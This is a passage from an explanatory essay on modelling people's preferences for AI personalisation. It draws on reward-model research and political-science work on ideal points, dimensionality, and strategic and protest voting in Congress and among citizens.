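| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, so they cover the general-purpose test poorly. SHP did better than either despite its smaller score gaps, which make answers harder to rank. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having much lower connectivity. Another reward model supplied the test's correct answers, so accuracy measures agreement with that model.

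Ruth's record is poorly connected in this sense. It could grow to hundreds of acts without ever setting lower rents against local control.

### Strength, noise and anchors

A single choice also doesn't show how strongly a person feels. Repeated choices can help, but they measure strength only relative to the noise in the person's own choices. If Ruth picks A 73% of the time, her score gap is 1. If her neighbor's preferences are twice as strong and his choices are twice as noisy, he will also pick A 73% of the time. Aiyer and Shao avoid this problem in their work on repeated comparisons by assuming that every user's choices are equally noisy and that the noise level is known. Without that assumption, their method for finding which option is best on average would give extra weight to people who choose consistently.

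*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to help estimate how strong a preference is, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. Some people are generally faster than others, so the method compares times only within one person's choices or some other similar group. In simulations, it matched a standard reward model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. In a public record, the size of a donation might offer a similar clue. Donations would also need to be compared within one person's giving, because $100 means less to a rich donor than to a poor one.

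Anchors can fix the scale more directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that gives each answer an average score r and a spread s, which represents disagreement about the answer. Comparisons can't determine either one uniquely, because adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

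They prove that two thresholds are enough to solve this. For each answer, the developer also needs to know how often people would rate it above a low threshold, t₁, and a high one, t₂. Write z₁ and z₂ for the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to those two rates. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of an answer's ratings are above the first threshold and 50% are above the second, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s are both 1. If only 69% are above the first and 50% are still above the second, z₁ is 0.5, so r is still 1 but s is 2. Comparisons alone couldn't determine r and s in either case.

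On four datasets in which people's preferences diverged, the anchored model outperformed the alternatives that Fang and colleagues tried. But they took the anchor labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the scale reflects those models' standard of "good", including any bias in it. Asking users for the labels would avoid that but bring back the problem with the survey scale, since Ruth's "good" may be stricter than her neighbor's. To compare the two, both would have to rate some of the same answers, and we would have to assume that they saw the same merits in them.

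### Checking a particular dataset

To test whether a person's record is informative enough to answer a particular question, a developer can look for different profiles that fit the record equally well and compare their answers. General theorems can't establish this for a particular record. Suppose one set of weights makes low rents three times as important to Ruth as local control, another reverses the ratio, and both fit all ten of her acts. If the first gives an 80% chance that she wants the referendum to pass and the second gives 20%, her record isn't enough to determine which estimate is right, no matter how certain either looks by itself. The analyst can check the assumption of symmetry the same way, by refitting the votes with utilities that fall faster on one side and seeing whether the prediction changes.

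The data collection method can also reveal a problem. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be unsuitable if the preferred answer is an edited version of the rejected one, because the two answers are not independent. Experiments that plant known preferences, as in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), can test whether a method recovers those preferences when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for real users.

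If equally good profiles differ, choosing between them takes a different kind of evidence. For Ruth, that would be a choice between lower rents and local control, preferably one she makes in private. The assistant could ask whether she would accept a state rule that overrode the town's plan if it lowered rents. Another ten votes on bus lanes and library budgets might not bring the two sets of weights any closer.

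## How many dimensions a person's values need

Ruth Calder's votes on bus lanes can show what she thinks about local control only if opinions on the two subjects tend to correlate. If they don't, the assistant needs another axis or separate evidence about local control. Political scientists have argued for decades about how many axes a profile needs, and the answer is quite different for politicians and voters.

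### When to stop adding axes

Adding an axis never makes a model fit a voting record worse, and with enough axes any record fits perfectly. For nine councillors, eight axes are always enough. Fit alone therefore can't determine how many axes to use. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) point out in *Polarization and Ideology* that the spatial model doesn't determine the number either, and that researchers choose it by judgment.

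Poole and Rosenthal judged each axis by how many more votes it lets the model classify correctly and how many parameters it adds. In the Senate, a third axis would have raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point and required 77,479 more parameters, so they stopped at two. They also fitted up to 50 axes to three separate Houses. In the House of 1981–82, axes after the second added almost nothing. In the House of 1851–52, when the party system was breaking up over slavery, even four axes classified only 78% of votes correctly. They concluded that voting in Congress is either simple or close to chaotic.

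Their second axis mattered most between 1939 and 1970, largely because of civil rights. The Senate's final vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 split South from North almost entirely along that axis. By contrast, the 1947 vote to override President Truman's veto of the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted labor unions, followed the main left-right axis.

In *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes*, Heckman and Snyder (1996) found more dimensions than Poole and Rosenthal did. Leibon, Pauls and colleagues (2011), in *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data*, say the number was usually at least five. Heckman and Snyder start from a table of how similarly each pair of legislators votes, break it down into separate patterns called eigenvectors, and use the significant ones as axes. They conclude that legislators vote on more than ideology, and that there are too many dimensions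 for the median voter model, in which the person in the middle of a single line decides the outcome.

People who read the data correctly can still reach different conclusions under the two criteria. Suppose a House of 440 members holds 1,000 votes, of which 20 concern farming, and an extra axis raises accuracy on those 20 from 70% to 90%. The axis prevents 1,760 errors, far too many to be luck. But the House made 440,000 decisions, so overall accuracy rises by only 0.4 percentage points. The axis therefore belongs in a full account of what influences legislators but not in a compact summary of Congress.

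An assistant has a reason to keep a dimension that rarely affected a user's past behavior, because the user's next question may depend on it. If the referendum depends on a local-control axis that affected only one or two of Ruth's past acts, a model without that axis could predict her past acts very well and still give her bad advice.

Leibon and colleagues find that both sides are partly right. They group legislators with similar records, subtract each group's typical voting pattern, and look for new groups in what remains, repeating this until only noise is left. In the Senate of 2003–04, the first grouping followed party along one dimension, but the second divided senators differently. Together, the groupings reproduced votes better than either NOMINATE or a six-factor version of Heckman and Snyder's model.

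Poole and Rosenthal anticipated the objection that one axis might classify votes well even if there were really more, since it has some success on any vote that isn't at right angles to it. They calculated how well one axis would do if legislators were spread evenly over a two-dimensional disk and voted with the error rate their two-axis model implied. It would classify 69.4% of votes correctly, compared with about 80% in the real Congress. This is a good argument against members being spread evenly in many directions, but it doesn't rule out more than one dimension when members cluster by party, as they do in Congress.

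### How agendas and parties hide dimensions

Standard methods also ignore the order of votes. A vote against a proposal is a vote for whatever is already in place, which is usually the last proposal that passed. NOMINATE and similar methods instead let the "no" outcome of each vote fall anywhere in the policy space. *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model* (Clinton and Meirowitz, 2001) uses an example with three legislators to show how this can hide a dimension.

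Suppose Ann, Ben and Ruth vote on three plans for the same site. Plan A passes, with only Ruth against it. Plan B, which would replace A, gets only Ann's vote. Then all three vote to replace A with plan C. If we ignore the order of the votes, they fit perfectly on a line with Ann on the left, Ben in the middle and Ruth on the right. The cutpoint for A lies between Ben and Ruth, the one for B lies between Ann and Ben, and the one for C lies beyond all three.

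Once we take the order into account, a single line can't explain the votes. Ruth alone preferred the original site to A, so A must be to her left. Ann alone preferred B to A, so A must be to Ann's right. Plan A therefore lies between them, and any move from A along the line takes the site further from one of them. Yet both voted to move from A to C. To explain their votes, we need a second axis, perhaps the height of the buildings, in addition to their number.

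Clinton and Meirowitz prove that ignoring the agenda sometimes leads an analyst to find fewer axes than using it would, and never more, provided the analyst tests whether each further axis is needed and is worried enough about using too few. This happens because the free "no" outcomes can absorb disagreements that would otherwise require another axis. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in practice, and their application to the first House of Representatives (1789–1791) uses only one axis. In that application, adding the agenda barely changed the legislators' positions, which correlated at 0.97 with the usual estimates, but it changed the votes' cutpoints much more, with a correlation of only 0.25.

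Party discipline can also hide dimensions. If leaders get their members to vote together on farming and foreign policy, votes on both subjects will divide the chamber the same way, whatever the members think. Aldrich and colleagues cite research on the Confederate Congress, where there were no strong parties and the usual low-dimensional pattern disappeared.

Their own argument doesn't require any pressure. They simulated legislatures of 101 members who voted according to their separate views on up to twenty issues, with some random error. When the parties had the same average views, one axis fitted the votes as well as it does in real Senates only if the true number of dimensions was three or fewer. But when the parties were far enough apart on even a few issues, the votes appeared to have only one or two dimensions, even if the true number was fifteen.

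Suppose two equally large parties differ on four of fifteen issues, with averages 4 apart on each of the four. Within each party, members' views on the fifteen issues are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two parties' averages is √(4 × 4²), or 8, so each is 4 from the center. Members' positions have a variance of 1 + 4², or 17, along the line joining the averages, and a variance of 1 in each of the other fourteen directions. A method that looks for the largest differences will find that line and may treat the other directions as noise. Poole and Rosenthal's calculation doesn't cover this case because it is for positions spread evenly over a disk, without separate parties.

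Aldrich and colleagues recommend analyzing each party separately. When they did this for the US Senate from 1945 to 2010, the evidence for a small number of dimensions became relatively weak. Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, still describe the number of dimensions as contested.

### What ordinary people's answers contain

Most users of an AI system have never held office. The best evidence about how their opinions are organized comes from *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018), which reanalyzed a survey by Broockman. In January 2014, Broockman asked 1,137 Americans 13 policy questions on subjects such as taxes, abortion and immigration, and 513 of them answered again in late February. The middle option on each question was current policy, the options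 on either side of it were the typical positions of the two parties, and the outer options were more extreme.

Their model has three terms. For person i, question j and occasion t, the leaning behind the answer is

y = βⱼxᵢ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ.

Here x is the person's ideal point on one axis and β is how strongly the question depends on that axis. The second term, v, is the person's idiosyncratic preference on that question, which stays the same on both occasions. The third, e, is response instability, which is different each time. If x has a variance of 1 and the three terms are independent, the variance of the answers to a question is

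β² + ω² + σ²,

where ω² is the variance of v and σ² is the variance of e. Dividing each part by the total gives its share.

Averaged over the 13 questions, the axis accounts for 14% of the variation, idiosyncratic preference for 42% and instability for 45% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Adding a second axis raises the first share to 24% and leaves instability unchanged, so the idiosyncratic share must fall to about 31%. The second axis is nearly as useful as the first here, unlike in Congress.

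| Respondents | Axes | Ideology | Idiosyncratic preference | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| Everyone | 2 | 24% | about 31% | 45% |
| More politically knowledgeable half | 1 | 23% | about 39% | 38% |
| Less politically knowledgeable half | 1 | 12% | about 37% | 51% |

People who know more about politics give steadier answers that fit the axis better, but the idiosyncratic share is about the same in the more and less knowledgeable halves. So political knowledge doesn't seem to replace people's unusual combinations of views with a party's standard set. The best axis also differs between the halves. Among less knowledgeable people, opinions on guns and unions best predict opinions on other issues, but among more knowledgeable people they are some of the worst predictors.

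The shares also vary a lot by issue. The ideological share is largest for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. The idiosyncratic share is largest for immigration, and the unstable share is largest for unions. A profile could therefore be reliable about a user's views on immigration, if it had evidence on immigration specifically, but unreliable about their views on unions even if the user had been asked about them.

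### Why the survey had to ask twice

In a single survey, v and e always appear as a sum, so an unexpected answer is as ambiguous as Ruth's vote for the police cameras. Adding more people or questions to the same survey wouldn't separate v from e.

A second survey separates them because v carries over and e doesn't. The correlation between a person's two leanings on the same question is the share of the variation that is stable:

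(β² + ω²)/(β² + ω² + σ²).

With the average shares, this comes to about 0.56. If everything outside the axis were noise rather than idiosyncratic preferences, it would be only 0.14. The first survey would look the same in both cases. When Lauderdale and colleagues used only the January answers, they got nearly the same estimate for ideology but could no longer separate idiosyncratic preferences from noise.

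Two surveys aren't enough to distinguish instability from a real change of mind, although few people are likely to have changed their views on many issues in about six weeks. A third survey, say in April, would help. If opinions really change, the January answers should resemble the February answers more than the April ones. If the differences are just noise, the January answers should resemble both equally.

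Some of the instability is in how far people want policy to move rather than in which direction. When Lauderdale and colleagues grouped the answers into three categories (left of current policy, current policy, and right of it), the ideological share rose to 20%, and the share due to instability fell by the same amount. This is mildly encouraging for Ruth's referendum, which asks only whether to change the rule.

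### Politicians and citizens on the same questions

Broockman also surveyed state legislators. On the questions both groups answered, one axis accounts for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. Since these are survey answers, a legislature's agenda can't explain the difference, though party loyalty may have shaped what legislators said. The legislators answered only once, so the other 45% of their variation could come from idiosyncratic preferences, unstable answers or both.

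To see what these shares mean for prediction, suppose a question divides people evenly and the leanings follow a bell curve. If the axis accounts for a share s of the variation, someone who knew a person's exact position and guessed the side it pointed to would be right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

This gives 77% for state legislators and 63% for citizens. Guessing that a citizen will take the same side as last time on the same question would be right about 69% of the time. So one old answer to the same question can predict a citizen's answer better than a perfect measurement on a general axis.

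Lauderdale and colleagues warn that surveying other issues could give different shares, and they expect opinions on less familiar issues to be less stable. The people who answered twice also knew somewhat more about politics than those who dropped out, which probably makes opinion look more organized than it is. In their later book on British panel data, *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, the same researchers conclude that idiosyncratic opinion makes electoral politics highly multidimensional and therefore volatile.

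### Letting a position vary by issue

Between a single axis and a separate profile for every issue, there is room for a model that gives each person a general position and adjusts it where the evidence demands. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, do this for Congress. Their formula is

P(yes) = σ((x + z₁θ₁ + … + z₇₄θ₇₄)a + b).

Each θ is the proportion of a bill's text that concerns one of 74 issues, and each z is the legislator's adjustment on that issue. The bill's a and b play the same roles as the discrimination parameter and the cutpoint. The model assumes that most adjustments are close to zero, so it moves a legislator on an issue only if the votes provide good evidence for doing so.

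Suppose Ruth's general position is 1, her adjustment on local control is −1.5, and the referendum is half about housing and half about local control. Her position on the referendum is then 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. With a = 1 and b = 0, her chance of voting yes falls from 73% to 56%. But the highway petition is the only direct evidence about local control in her record, so the model would probably estimate a much smaller adjustment.

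The adjustments help most with legislators who don't fit the usual order. In the House of 2009–10, a one-axis model correctly classified 98% of all votes but only 80% of those cast by Ron Paul, a Texas Republican who consistently opposed US involvement in foreign wars. On a resolution praising the community-service program AmeriCorps, the one-axis model misclassified 31 of 408 votes, and the adjusted model misclassified one.

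Average gains on held-out votes were small. In the same House, the typical probability that the model gave to a legislator's actual vote rose from about 92.6% to 92.7%. But the gains were consistent across Congresses and disappeared when Gerrish and Blei shuffled the issues among the bills, so they came from the bills' subjects. The largest improvements tended to come on procedural matters, such as when to adjourn, where party control of the agenda plays a large part. An issue adjustment can therefore reflect party tactics as well as personal convictions.

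Congress is an easy case for a single axis because it has two parties. Lee, Kim and Jin (2026), in *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature*, studied the Korean National Assembly of 2004–2008, where one-dimensional methods contradict each other. NOMINATE puts the liberal Uri Party near the center and the social democratic Democratic Labor Party on the far left. A Bayesian method puts the Uri Party on the far left and moves the Democratic Labor Party to the right. With two axes, one separates the Uri Party from the conservatives and the other separates the Democratic Labor Party from both. No position on a single axis represents such a party well, so small differences between methods may determine where it is placed.

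They compared models with one to six axes on several standard criteria. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, heavily penalizes each extra parameter. WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates how well a model would predict new votes of the same kind. Lower scores are better on both.

| Axes | BIC | WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,845 | 39,483 |
| 2 | 62,896 | 36,680 |
| 3 | 71,284 | 36,454 |
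| 6 | 97,144 | 35,731 |

On the same votes, BIC selects one axis and WAIC selects six. The researchers chose two because WAIC improves far more with the second axis than with any later one. A better reason for choosing two than either criterion is that their conclusions about particular issues were similar with two to six axes but different with one. A developer could likewise stop adding axes when more of them no longer change what the assistant would do.

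To estimate positions on issues, they measured how close each legislator was to each bill on the two-axis map and related that closeness to the bill's subject. The two large parties were far apart on taxation and close together on land and regional development. On social legislation, the Democratic Labor Party, despite its left-wing reputation, was on average closer to the conservatives than to the Uri Party.

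However, this method allows less individuality than Gerrish and Blei's. Each legislator's issue profile comes from a location on the map, so two legislators at the same point get essentially the same profile on all eight subjects. The method can show how party divisions change from issue to issue, but not that a legislator disagrees with her neighbors on the map only about police cameras.

### A politician's profile and a private citizen's

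For a politician with a long voting record, a developer can sensibly start with one or two axes. The developer can then add adjustments for issues on which the politician has voted several times, estimating them by comparing the politician with party colleagues. For a private citizen, a general axis should count for much less, and the profile should keep evidence about each issue separate, as numbers or in words.

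A single surprising act still shouldn't count for too much. Suppose the assistant knows a citizen's position on the axis, and one of her answers departs from what that position predicts. Using the average shares from the American survey, the best estimate is that 0.42/(0.42 + 0.45), or 48%, of the departure comes from a stable preference. If she departs by the same amount on two separate occasions, the noise partly averages out and the share rises to 65%, and after four occasions it reaches 79%.

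Ruth falls between the two cases. She holds office, but a town councillor's views may be less organized by party than a state legislator's. Her vote for the police cameras was probably more deliberate than a survey answer, so the assistant could treat more than half of the surprise as real. With only one such vote, it can't calculate how much more. It should treat her highway petition similarly, as evidence that she cares about local control.

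### What would settle the number for AI behavior

Opinions on Medicare and immigration don't show how many dimensions are needed to describe people's preferences about AI. Users may differ over how blunt an assistant should be, how readily it should refuse a risky request, whether it should act without asking, and whether it should volunteer a view on politics. Those preferences might all reflect a general attitude to caution, or they might be unrelated.

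To find out, researchers would need the same people to answer the same comparisons in many such areas, on at least three occasions some weeks apart. They would also need several differently worded comparisons in each area. Otherwise, a person who consistently reacts oddly to one phrase would appear to have an idiosyncratic preference about the whole area. Existing datasets are poorly suited to this because most users contribute only a few comparisons, usually on prompts that nobody else saw.

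Researchers could then leave out one area at a time and try to predict people's answers in it from their answers in the others. If the predictions captured most of the stable variation, a few axes would be enough. If people's answers were consistent over time but hard to predict from other areas, a profile would need separate evidence for each area. If their answers kept changing, a more detailed profile would mostly record noise. Researchers should repeat the analysis within countries, parties and other large groups, since two groups that disagree about everything could make many dimensions look like one. They would also have to report results for each area, so that an average didn't hide the results for a rare but important kind of choice.

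Even from a clear answer, developers would learn only how many numbers to estimate (choosing how many scoring functions to use in a reward model is a related decision). The study would also need participants' votes, donations or posts to test whether developers could estimate those numbers from a public record. For example, Ruth's vote against the parking garage may not help predict how blunt she wants her assistant to be.

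## Sincere and strategic behavior

An analyst can recover ideal points even if everyone votes strategically, as long as they all do it in the same way. Strategic voters base their votes on what they expect to happen if the motion passes or fails. The spatial model needs two outcomes, and it works equally well whether those are the motion's own terms or the results people expect. Clinton warns of problems when some people vote on the motion itself and others on its expected results.

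Suppose Ruth Calder sits on a planning committee of five. On a scale of how much to build, the existing car park is at 0, a proposed apartment block is at 1, and an amendment to double the block would put it at 2. The committee votes first on the amendment and then on whether to build the resulting plan. Only Ruth and another member, Dina, prefer the doubled block to the car park, so it would lose the final vote by three to two. The original block would win by the same margin. Anyone who knows how the members would vote can therefore see that passing the amendment would save the car park.

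| Vote on the amendment | Ideal point | Everyone sincere | Everyone strategic | Only Ruth sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carl | 0.8 | No | No | No |
| Dina | 1.2 | No | No | No |
| Ruth | 1.8 | Yes | No | Yes |

If everyone is sincere, a cutpoint of 1.5 separates Ruth from the rest. If everyone is strategic, the cutpoint is 0.5, and the discrimination parameter changes sign because the yes votes now come from the low end. Either pattern fits the councillors' true order. But if only Ruth is sincere, no single cutpoint can separate Ann, Ben and Ruth from Carl and Dina. A one-axis method then has a reason to move Ruth toward Ann and Ben, the two people she disagrees with most. (Her sincerity also costs her the apartments, since the amendment passes and the doubled block then fails.)

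A profile in words can be wrong even when strategic voting is uniform. It might record that Ann voted for a bigger apartment block, although she wanted no block. Clinton notes that strategic voting also makes it risky to link two councils' scales through a motion they share. Someone with Ann's views would vote against the same amendment in a town where the doubled block would win the final vote.

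### How Ocasio-Cortez became a moderate

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, entered the US House in 2019 as one of its best-known progressives, but NOMINATE ranked her as more conservative than 69% of Democrats in the 116th House (2019–2020). Her allies in the group known as the Squad, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, also received surprisingly moderate scores.

*Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* (Lewis, 2026) traces these estimates to 13 votes. On each, all four members voted no, and NOMINATE gave their votes an average probability below 40%. The most influential vote was on emergency border spending. The four were the only Democrats to oppose it, and all but three Republicans also voted no.

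*Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) describes how Republicans and progressive Democrats voted together, for opposite reasons, against an early 2019 bill to prevent a government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it didn't fund a border wall, and progressive Democrats because it didn't cut spending on border detention enough.

Thirteen votes can outweigh hundreds because the model incurs a large loss when a member casts a vote it considered very unlikely. Suppose a member has cast 500 party-line votes and 13 protest votes. Moving her from the far left to the middle of her party lowers the probability of each party-line vote from 99.9% to 99.5% and raises the probability of each protest vote from 1% to 20%. The loss rises by about 2 across the party-line votes and falls by about 39 across the protest votes, so the model moves her. Lauren Underwood, another progressive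 who entered Congress in 2019, stayed with the party on the votes where Ocasio-Cortez protested. Underwood ranks third from the left among the 58 new Democrats, and Ocasio-Cortez ranks 29th.

Some of the Squad's later votes were strategic in a stricter sense. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how its members, by then six, opposed the 2021 infrastructure bill to keep their leverage over a larger bill on childcare, health care and climate. The same year, a bill to fund security at the Capitol passed by 213 to 212. Three of the six voted no and three voted "present", which counts for neither side. Ideal point models usually treat such abstentions as uninformative, so they would leave out the three "present" votes, which were also part of the protest.

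### A shift term for each vote

Seo and colleagues repair the estimates by adding one term to the usual formula:

P(yes) = Φ(βx − α + γ).

The shift term γ is separate for every combination of member and vote, and the method sets it to zero unless the vote fits very badly. The program repeats four steps:

1. It estimates how strongly each member leaned toward yes, given how she actually voted.
2. It compares that leaning with βx − α, the leaning that her position predicts.
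3. If the gap is larger than a threshold, normally 3, it sets γ equal to the gap. Otherwise γ is zero.
4. It subtracts the shifts and re-estimates the positions and the votes' parameters.

Suppose βx − α is 2, which gives a 97.7% chance of a yes vote, but the member votes no. Her leaning must have been negative, and its expected value is −0.37. The gap of 2.37 is below the threshold, so the shift γ stays at zero and the vote pulls her position to the right. If βx − α were 3, the gap would be 3.28. γ would then absorb the gap, and the vote would have almost no effect on her position. For a vote that starts without a shift, the threshold corresponds to a vote with a probability of about 1 in 300 under the model.

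The starting point matters because a model that has already moved a protester to the center assigns a higher probability to her protests. Seo and colleagues therefore start from a preliminary run with a lower threshold of 2.

In their simulations, 395 legislators cast 1,455 votes, and four of the most liberal members reversed up to 80 of theirs in protest. With 80 reversals each, the standard method placed the four more than 0.6 too far to the right, on a scale where the standard deviation of ideal points is about 1. The repaired method's errors stayed within 0.2. Without protests, the two methods agreed. The test favors the repaired method because the researchers reversed votes that separated left from right especially sharply, which are the easiest protests to detect.

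The corrected rankings for the actual House are very different from the standard ones. The table shows each member's percentile in the whole House, where 0 is the most liberal.

| Member | 2019–20, standard | 2019–20, corrected | 2021–22, standard | 2021–22, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocasio-Cortez | 47.5 | 3.2 | 43.0 | 0.9 |
| Omar | 43.0 | 2.0 | 40.8 | 1.6 |
| Tlaib | 43.9 | 4.5 | 45.9 | 0.7 |
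| Pressley | 40.5 | 4.3 | 28.8 | 0.2 |

The standard figures here come from a fast version of the Bayesian method, not from NOMINATE. Ocasio-Cortez's percentile of 47.5 is even less plausible than it looks, because Democrats held about 54% of the seats in 2019, so it puts her in roughly the most conservative eighth of her party. Some Republicans move the other way, including Thomas Massie, a libertarian known for voting against spending bills, who goes from the 76th percentile to the 99th.

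### Letting both ends oppose the middle

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery don't treat these votes as exceptions. Their model gives each motion a position of its own, and people become less likely to support it the further they are from it on either side. Write d for a member's position minus the motion's. With a discrimination parameter of 1,

P(yes) = (e^(d+t) + e^(2d+t)) / (1 + e^(d+t) + e^(2d+t) + e^(3d)).

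The four terms in the denominator represent opposing the motion from the left, supporting it from the left, supporting it from the right, and opposing it from the right. The parameter t controls the width of the range of support. If t is 1, a member at the motion's position votes yes with probability 73%, and a member three units away on either side votes yes with probability 12%. On 846 votes from the 116th House, this model also ranks the Squad as the most liberal members.

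It assumes that members judge a bill by whether it is close enough to what they want, not by whether it beats the status quo. The model can therefore explain a progressive's vote against a small improvement by her position, without treating it as a protest. The same approach suits surveys. People who say they are unhappy with how strictly the government enforces immigration law may want more enforcement or less. Similarly, a user who rejects an AI's moderately cautious answer may want more caution or less, and a reward that only rises or only falls with caution can't represent someone who wants a moderate amount.

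However, in this model two members at the same position have the same chance of opposing a given bill. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, point out that Barbara Lee's record is about as liberal as Ocasio-Cortez's, but Lee has not cast many protest votes. They give each member of the majority party her own protest rate, ρ, which applies only when at least 90% of her party votes yes:

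P(no) = ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − P),

where P is the ordinary spatial model's probability of a yes. Suppose ρ is 0.1. For a member on the far left with a P of 0.98, a no vote has a total probability of 0.118, and 0.1 of that comes from protest. The vote is 85% likely to be a protest, so it gets a weight of only 15% in estimating her position. For a conservative Democrat with a P of 0.4, the chance of a protest is 16%, and the vote counts almost fully.

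This distinction works well for Jared Golden, the only Democrat to vote against expanding background checks for gun purchases. The model treats his vote as conservative, in line with the rest of his record. In the 117th House, the standard method ranks the Squad's six members between 56th and 187th most liberal, while the adjusted one places all six among the seven most liberal. Protests account for fewer than one in 500 votes since the late 1880s, and in most Congresses the adjustment changes little. But a method that is accurate for Ocasio-Cortez's colleagues and wrong about her would be of little use to an assistant serving her.

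### Protest or real disagreement

None of these methods measures motive directly. The shift term measures how badly a vote fits, and a vote based on an idiosyncratic preference can fit just as badly as a protest vote. At least four of the 13 votes on Lewis's list concerned defense spending or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and the four members may have sincerely disagreed with their party about those subjects.

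Seo and colleagues tested their method on 13 documented cases of likely protest, and it detected nine. But these are the same 13 votes that Lewis selected because NOMINATE fitted them badly, and agreement between two measures of misfit is weak evidence about why members voted as they did. The method missed the four votes on which NOMINATE gave Underwood the lowest probabilities of voting yes, 82% to 90%. Seo and colleagues explain that other members also broke the expected pattern on those votes, so the Squad's dissent didn't stand out.

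They also prove that the model can still identify ideal points if fewer than half the members and fewer than half the votes have nonzero shifts. But the proof doesn't establish that a nonzero shift is a protest.

All three teams rely on outside evidence to interpret the votes. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use the members' public explanations. Seo and colleagues point to policies the Squad supports, such as the Green New Deal. Fowler and Lewis make the broadest check by comparing their estimates with positions based on campaign donations. Within the majority party, their adjusted estimates agreed with the donations better than the standard ones did in 20 of 21 Congresses. They also outperformed Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's estimates in seven of the ten Congresses where a comparison was possible. Protest votes may therefore account for some of the weak agreement between donations and votes within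 parties.

Fowler and Lewis also tried adding ordinary dimensions, but the results weren't close to their adjusted estimates. This counts against the idea that protest is just another dimension of ideology. But Duck-Mayr and Montgomery acknowledge that their own model could give wrong results if there were a dimension of party loyalty and loyalty declined toward the extremes.

The motive behind a legislator's votes can remain uncertain, as an older case shows. In the House of 1903–04, the adjustment moves Edward Vreeland, a New York Republican, from 95th most conservative to second. Fowler and Lewis suggest that he and several others were protesting against Speaker Joseph Cannon's new powers. But Vreeland later became Cannon's ally and took no part in the 1910 revolt against him. Fowler and Lewis concede that Vreeland may have changed his mind, or that something else explains his votes.

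A protest vote should stay in a legislator's profile even when it is correctly identified as a protest. Ignoring it makes the estimate of her position on the axis more accurate, but the vote may show which parts of a bill she cared about enough to defy her party.

### Oppositions and party leaders

In Britain's House of Commons, strategic voting may be too common to treat as an exception. Clinton cites a 2007 argument by Arthur Spirling and Iain McLean that the contest between government and opposition gives members reasons to vote strategically. Suppose a Labour government proposes a small increase in welfare payments. Conservatives may vote no to weaken the government, whatever they think of the increase, while left-wing Labour rebels vote no because they want a larger one. A standard model will place the rebels near the Conservatives, and its main axis will partly measure support for the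 government.

A method that looks for rare exceptions won't help if most of the opposition votes this way on most bills. A change of government would be more informative. Members who reverse their votes on similar bills when their party takes office were probably voting based on which party governed, while those who don't were more likely voting on the policy.

Party leaders are an easier case. Majority leaders in the US Senate sometimes vote with the minority when their own side is about to lose, because the rules then let them bring the question up again. Clinton reports research by Jason Roberts showing that these votes affect how extreme the leaders appear. An analyst who knows this rule can exclude those votes without guessing at anyone's feelings.

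### Do citizens choose the nearest candidate?

Ordinary voters don't leave hundreds of recorded choices, so their departures from the spatial model are harder to find. Degan and Merlo (2008), in *Do Voters Vote Ideologically?*, define ideological voting as choosing the nearest candidate in every race. They prove that a single election can't refute it, because if a voter's position is unknown, any vote is consistent with her being nearest to the candidate she chose. With two candidates in each race, a test generally requires more elections than the model has axes.

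Suppose the Democrat and the Republican running for president are at −0.5 and 0.5, and the candidates for the House are at −0.2 and 0.8. The cutpoints are 0 and 0.3. Someone at 0.2 would vote Republican for president and Democratic for the House. Nobody on the line would do the reverse, because that would require standing to the left of 0 and to the right of 0.3. More generally, with m two-candidate races and k axes, the largest number of voting combinations that can fit is

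C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k),

where C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t races out of m. With three races and two axes, at most seven of the eight combinations fit.

Degan and Merlo matched survey respondents' reported votes with the candidates' NOMINATE positions in seven presidential election years from 1972 to 2000. With one axis, 3.3% of the combinations of votes for president and House didn't fit sincere voting. With two axes and a Senate race added, the figure was below 1% in every year. These are minimum estimates because, when a candidate's position was unknown, they chose the one that made the most votes fit.

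Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, reach the opposite conclusion from similar data. They tested a two-axis model on 1,549 people who voted for president, Senate and House in 2000, 2004 or 2008. Only 50 voters (3.2%) violated the simplest version of the model. They still rejected the model at the 99% level when they let each voter weigh the axes differently.

The two conclusions are compatible because Degan and Merlo count the voters who certainly depart from the model, while Henry and Mourifié test whether the model could have produced the observed pattern of votes. A model that rules out a combination of votes can fail a formal test even if few people vote that way. The counts are less consistent. For 2000, which both studies cover, the rate of departures with two axes is below 1% in one and 4.7% in the other. The studies fill in missing positions differently,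 which may explain part of the gap.

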